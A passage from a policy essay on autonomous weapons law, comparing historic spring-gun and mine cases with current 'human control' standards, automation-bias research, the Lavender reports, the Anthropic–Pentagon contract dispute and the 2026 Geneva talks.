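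Schmitt also argues, as Arkin does, that people are less reliable than critics assume. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew close to two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. Schmitt also cites the *Vincennes*, because the ship's computers correctly showed that the Iranian airliner was climbing while the crew believed it was diving at them. Crootof cites the same disaster for the opposite purpose, noting that the ship's system had identified the airliner as a fighter. Both details can be true, because the system and the crew made separate errors and neither corrected the other.

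These cases show that having a person at the trigger guarantees little, but not that removing the person would help. In the Baltimore County alert, by contrast, two trained reviewers caught the software's error within minutes.

### Missile-defence guns and the mines that remain lawful

For decades, warships have carried guns that fire by themselves. The American close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun, can detect an incoming missile from its speed and altitude and shoot it down without a human order. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Patriot defend people on land in a similar way, under human supervision. A ban on every weapon that fires with no person at the trigger would cover the ships' guns, which hardly anyone wants to ban.

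Supporters of a ban can reply that these systems mostly shoot at missiles, to save people who are about to die, when there are only seconds to act and nobody could decide properly. That resembles the English exemption for a house where a family is asleep. It is a good reply, but supporters who make it concede that their objection was never only that no person decides to fire. It also depends on the target, the danger and the surroundings.

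Defensive systems can also cause harm, even when they are designed to attack only a narrow class of targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed three airmen by shooting down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for missiles.

A harder objection is that states have long accepted mines and continue to use them, which makes it difficult to argue that the law of war contains a general rule against weapons that fire without a human decision. The Swiss demining organisation FSD points out that the Ottawa ban does not cover anti-vehicle or naval mines. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, says weapons experts reported in March 2026 that American forces had scattered anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz in Iran.

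English judges accepted spring guns in 1820, but Parliament banned most of them seven years later, so long acceptance of a practice does not show that it is right. States have repeatedly attached conditions to victim-triggered weapons, including warnings, fences, records, time limits and a duty to clear the weapons afterwards. An autonomous weapon with none of these conditions would be less strictly controlled than sea mines were in 1907.

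### How domestic cases could count in international law

No international court has to follow *Katko* or *Bird v Holbrook*. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists treaties, custom and "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations" as sources of law. The court can also consult judicial decisions, including those of national courts, as a subsidiary means of determining the rules. But a judgment about an Iowa farmhouse is not evidence of what states believe the law of war requires.

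General principles of law are a more promising route. Under a test the UN's International Law Commission proposed in 2023, a principle must be common to the world's various legal systems and compatible with the international legal system.

It would be hard to show that the spring-gun rule meets the first part. Almost all the cases in its favour come from England and the United States, and courts in Kentucky, Alabama and Texas allowed some spring guns. A proper survey would also have to cover civil-law countries. Some Brazilian lawyers, for example, treat a protective device as self-defence arranged in advance. That view is close to the "were he present" rule and would not amount to a ban.

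International judges have already faced this difficulty with another defence, duress. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who helped to shoot prisoners near Srebrenica, told the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal that his own side would have killed him if he had refused. In 1997 two of the appeal judges surveyed national laws and found no common rule on whether duress excuses killing innocent people. The tribunal rejected the defence by three votes to two, and the majority relied partly on policy.

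Justice Burrough's maxim has the best chance of passing the first part of the test, because most legal systems probably accept that nobody can escape a prohibition on killing by using a machine. It would also fit the law of war, but would add almost nothing to it, because distinction already applies to every attack, whatever the weapon. The broader rule against killing people who pose no threat would fail the second part, because it contradicts combatant status.

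An international court has already recognized a similar duty to warn. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The Hague convention of 1907 covered only wartime, so the court relied instead on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". It did not cite a spring-gun case, though Chief Justice Best had similarly blamed Holbrook for failing to give warning.

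The court's phrase resembles the Martens clause, which the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed at the Hague in 1899. In its modern form, the clause says that where no treaty applies, people remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology.

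Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. Some read it cautiously, as a reminder that states are not free to do whatever the treaties fail to mention. Others think it can make a weapon unlawful for offending humanity or public conscience, even if no other rule forbids it. *Losing Humanity* suggested that autonomous weapons might contravene the clause. Opponents answer that the clause only fills gaps in the law, and that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions leave no gap here.

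On the bolder reading, two centuries of spring-gun law would be some evidence of what people's consciences will not accept. The evidence would be mixed, because many Iowans were outraged on the Brineys' behalf and five democracies have just decided that they need landmines.

The remaining use for the spring-gun cases is persuasion. Diplomats can borrow reasoning from any court, and the talks on autonomous weapons have given them the chance, although Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported in September that agreement was in doubt. If a delegate quotes *Katko*, opponents will reply that Katko was not a soldier. Brickell's opinion in *Simpson* would be harder to dismiss, because he was worried about a child or a madman wandering into the gun's path, and the law of war protects them too.

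## Rules requiring human judgment before force

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose protocols restrict mines and booby-traps. Nearly all of them say that people must have some role in decisions to use force, but they disagree about what that role should be. Diplomats can use "human control" to describe a rule that requires a person to approve every shot or one that requires only that an officer decide to switch the weapon on.

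### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The British group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it asked the British government to require such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude a person who presses a button whenever a screen prompts him. In later papers, the group explained that the user needs a predictable weapon, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and enough time to think and intervene. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty, also wants users to understand how the system works (*Statement on Box V*, 2026).

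Even this formula does not plainly require a decision about each shot. Under the law of war, a single attack can be an hour-long bombardment that destroys twenty vehicles, so an officer who understood and controlled the whole bombardment might satisfy the formula.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that exercising judgment does not require manual control.

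Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as a supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from a salvo of missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive requires a good deal of human judgment, but most of it comes long before the weapon fires, and nobody has to approve a particular target.

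### What the UN text requires

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which drafts proposals in Geneva, provisionally agreed in December 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep these weapons within the law. Under its *Rolling text* (2025), states were to provide this partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. They were also to ensure that the weapon could not significantly change its own mission and that someone could deactivate it in time.

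Pakistan had proposed a distinction between judgment and control, which the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 sets out in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Judgment means answering the legal questions, such as whether the target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting, stopping or redirecting the attack. An officer who sees on a screen that a missile is about to hit a school, but cannot divert it, has judgment without control. The Brineys controlled where their shotgun pointed and when it was armed, but they made no judgment about Marvin Katko.

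The final report that the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 used the reordered phrase "control and human judgment". Portugal and Pakistan had argued for the original order because the new one no longer made clear that the control was human, so a machine might exercise it. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to put "human" before both nouns. Greece also preferred the original order but accepted the change because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

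The experts also deleted several limits from the June draft. Hankyoreh 21 says these included the cap on the number of engagements, the rule against a weapon changing its own targets without human approval, and a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Israel opposed that ban, arguing that the law requires commanders only to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm, based on the information they have before an attack. The United States thought the ban duplicated another paragraph. Austria replied that the sentence had been in the draft for a long time without objection.

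Israel is right that the law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known. But commanders who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do have very little information for estimating the harm, and the deleted ban would have stopped them from using that ignorance as an excuse.

Suppose an army releases a drone over a valley for six hours to attack anyone carrying a rifle. Hankyoreh 21 points out that software trained to find riflemen may have learned to find people holding something long and thin, and may therefore attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. The table shows how each formula, including the Red Cross proposal described below, would probably apply to the drone.

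| Formula | What people must decide | Would it allow the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Each attack, with good information and time to intervene | Probably not, since nobody knows who will be in the valley |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Whether to develop, field and launch the weapon | Possibly, after senior officials have reviewed it |
| UN draft, December 2025 | The launch, within limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | Probably not, because it would restrict such weapons to "military objects" |
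| UN report, September 2026 | Whatever compliance with the law of war requires | Possibly |
| Red Cross proposal | The launch, and only against certain objects | No, because it looks for people |

### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It has also asked states to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use of all other autonomous weapons, keep them away from civilians, and make sure that a person can supervise them and switch them off.

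ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives exact wording for the ban on weapons that target people. The ban would cover systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile, the stored description that a weapon compares with its sensor data, represents a person. The quoted phrase follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine, so the ban would apply to a mine that recognises soldiers as well as a gun that fires at human shapes, however accurately either weapon recognises people.

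The ICRC would confine other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships, whose military character doesn't depend on their current use. A bus carrying troops is also a lawful target, but only while the army is using it, and it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes. Because the rule depends on what the weapon is designed to target, it would permit a drone to destroy a tank with its crew inside.

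The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use force only as a last resort, and the ICRC thinks using such a weapon would probably break that rule.

An army could reply that enemy infantry are lawful targets and that some front lines have had no civilians near them for months. The ICRC's claim about realistic combat is a prediction, and it may be wrong about a trench in an evacuated zone. States that left the mine ban because they feared an invasion would have the same reason to stay out of this one. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an operator could switch a drone from a target profile for tanks to one for people within hours, and inspecting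 only the hardware would not reveal the change.

### Judgment at design, activation and firing

People can exercise judgment over a weapon at three different times:

- **Design:** engineers and officials decide what the weapon will recognise, test it, and approve or reject it.
- **Activation:** a commander or owner decides where and when to switch it on and what it may attack.
- **Firing:** an operator looks at a particular person or object and decides whether to shoot.

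People who set spring guns often thought carefully when setting them, as the Brineys did when they chose where to aim, but courts did not accept this as a substitute for judgment at the moment of firing. Many setters lost simply because they could not lawfully have shot a thief in person, though this does not explain why § 85 does not excuse a setter's reasonable mistake, or why Green's plea of self-defence failed. Both results rest on the difference between deciding in advance about whoever might come through a door and judging the person who actually does. Burke's phrase "without mercy or discretion" reflects the same distinction.

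A military rule that requires human judgment only at activation may prohibit very little, since somebody always switches the weapon on. In an incident near Bakhmut in about 2024, ten Ukrainian drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants. Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Somebody had selected the area he was talking about. If only enemy soldiers were in the field, the attack may have been lawful, but it would also have killed a soldier who had just thrown down his rifle.

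Some rules require a human decision at the moment of firing. The Ottawa Convention permits a mine that a soldier detonates, and the Dallas police decided when to set off the charge on their robot. The UN experts used a finer distinction to define autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, their chair explained that a group of targets means one that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon sent against that formation could fall outside the definition, whereas one sent to find tanks and choose among them would fall inside it. The distinction makes sense because an officer who has identified a column of vehicles has judged those particular vehicles, while one who has approved only the category "tanks" has left the machine to decide which objects belong in it.

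### Limits on time, area and targets

Armies already rely on judgments made before impact. A gunner fires a shell that may land a minute later. Little is likely to change in that minute, so nobody thinks a person must decide again while the shell is in the air. Defenders of advance judgment argue that a commander's decision to use an autonomous weapon can likewise be made in advance if the commander limits the weapon tightly enough.

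The argument works well for duration. Suppose that civilian vehicles cross a stretch of desert at random, about once every 50 hours on average. A weapon active there for 30 minutes has about a 1% chance of encountering one. The chance rises to about 11% over six hours and 97% over a week. The commander may have checked the area equally carefully before each mission, but the check becomes less reliable over time, and the Brineys' gun had been set for five weeks when it fired.

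The other limits protect people less than they seem to. A typical spring gun covered a single doorway and fired once, so it would have met a limit on area or on the number of engagements. Spring guns still killed policemen and boys because the people who set them had not limited the type of target.

The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature matters more than a small perimeter because a target's status can change after a commander approves an attack. A warship will still be a warship half an hour later, so the commander's earlier judgment will probably still be correct when the weapon strikes, but a soldier can surrender in a second. Advance judgment can therefore be adequate for a weapon that attacks radars in open water for a short time, but it is much less reliable for one that searches for people. A commander could reduce the risk of attacking someone who has surrendered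 by having an operator watch over a video link and abort if necessary, but a person would then be exercising some judgment at the moment of firing.

### Do people check what a machine tells them?

A rule requiring a person to approve each attack assumes that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily.

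Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people defer to a machine's advice about killing in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They first showed participants pictures of civilian victims so that they would take the task seriously. In a simulated drone operation, participants then saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, most participants changed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

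The participants were not trained officers, and the task was deliberately hard to remember. But trained people also make this kind of mistake. In a 2025 experiment, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

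Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found a similar pattern in 2026, in experiments with 1,372 people who solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when the researchers had secretly set it to give wrong answers. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after its mistakes. Paying them for correct answers and giving them feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

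People do not always defer to automated advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. The reviewers who cancelled the false gun alert in Baltimore County had an image to examine and no reason to fear for their own lives.

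Deferring to good advice can save lives. If a machine is right 95% of the time and an unaided officer is right 80% of the time, the officer will make fewer mistakes by agreeing with it. But human approval is supposed to catch the 5% of cases the machine gets wrong, and these experiments suggest that people are bad at catching errors once a machine has given a confident answer.

### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

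In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

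The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that such systems only helped analysts cross-check information, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. *AI: Seek and Destroy* (Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli, 2026) describes human oversight of Lavender and a related system called Gospel as often no more than "a multi-second rubber stamp".

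Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because an officer approved each name and a pilot or operator carried out the strike. By the officers' account, people gave thousands of these approvals while adding almost nothing to Lavender's selections, and this would have satisfied a rule that required only human approval. Lavender was not the only cause of bad approvals. The officers also said that their superiors had pressed them for more targets and had allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians, and an officer with those orders might have approved bad targets from a handwritten list too.

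A better rule would set requirements for approval, such as evidence that did not come from the machine, a minimum time for review except in an emergency, and the freedom to refuse without punishment. Inspectors could also compare how often operators reject the system's suggestions with how often those suggestions are wrong. If one suggestion in ten is wrong and operators reject one in a hundred, they miss at least nine-tenths of the errors.

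### American law and the dispute with Anthropic

Congress has mostly asked the Defense Department for information about autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2024 requires the department to report changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the weapons it approves and deploys. The directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the department from using an autonomous weapon to kill without human authorisation.

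Slotkin's bill followed a public dispute between the department and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and allowed the military to use Claude for many purposes, including intelligence analysis and planning, but it prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful" uses by 27 February.

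Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He wrote that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger both American troops and civilians. He did not object to such weapons in principle. He said they might prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. His position is closer to Arkin's than to that of Heyns and Asaro, since a sufficiently reliable machine would meet his objection.

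The department answered that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operated without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected that a supplier wanted to decide which military operations were acceptable. Officials argued that the law and an elected government should decide that, and that commanders could not stop in an emergency to ask a company for permission. The principle is reasonable, because a company answers to its owners, and another company might use the same power to impose worse conditions.

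But "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does. American law does not require human approval of each target, and neither does Directive 3000.09. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the deadline, published a clause that forbids using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause cites the 2023 directive, which requires appropriate judgment and lets the department decide what is appropriate.

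When Anthropic held out, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures and found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeal court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case, and scheduled argument for May. The courts were deciding whether the government could penalise Anthropic in this way, not whether an autonomous weapon needs a human operator.

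### The Geneva talks in November 2026

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In December 2025 it passed a resolution by 164 votes to 6, with Russia and the United States among the six against. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, but no single state can block them, whereas any of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block a decision made under it.

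The major military powers explained their positions in September, while preparing for the convention's Review Conference, as the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows:

- **Russia** saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that human control was important but that each state should choose its form, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.
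- **The United States** wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with states voluntarily sharing what they do. ThePrint reported in March that it opposed a new binding treaty, as Russia did.
- **China** supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2022 it had proposed banning only weapons that combined several extreme features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon anyway.
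- **India** wanted further discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. It had voted against the General Assembly's first resolution in 2023.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the parties to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Midway through the conference, 98 states supported some kind of binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

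Most states at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night of the conference. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status it left open. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for finishing the work.

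The experts' new task is slightly more definite than their earlier ones. In 2021 the parties told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties asked for the elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself. But any party can still keep it from being binding. The experts' September report, the natural starting point, also no longer contains several of the limits that would make a commander's advance judgment more trustworthy.

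States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1997. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks, because the major military powers might stay out. No single state could veto a separate treaty, and it could include the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people. But Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban, and they could refuse to join this treaty too.
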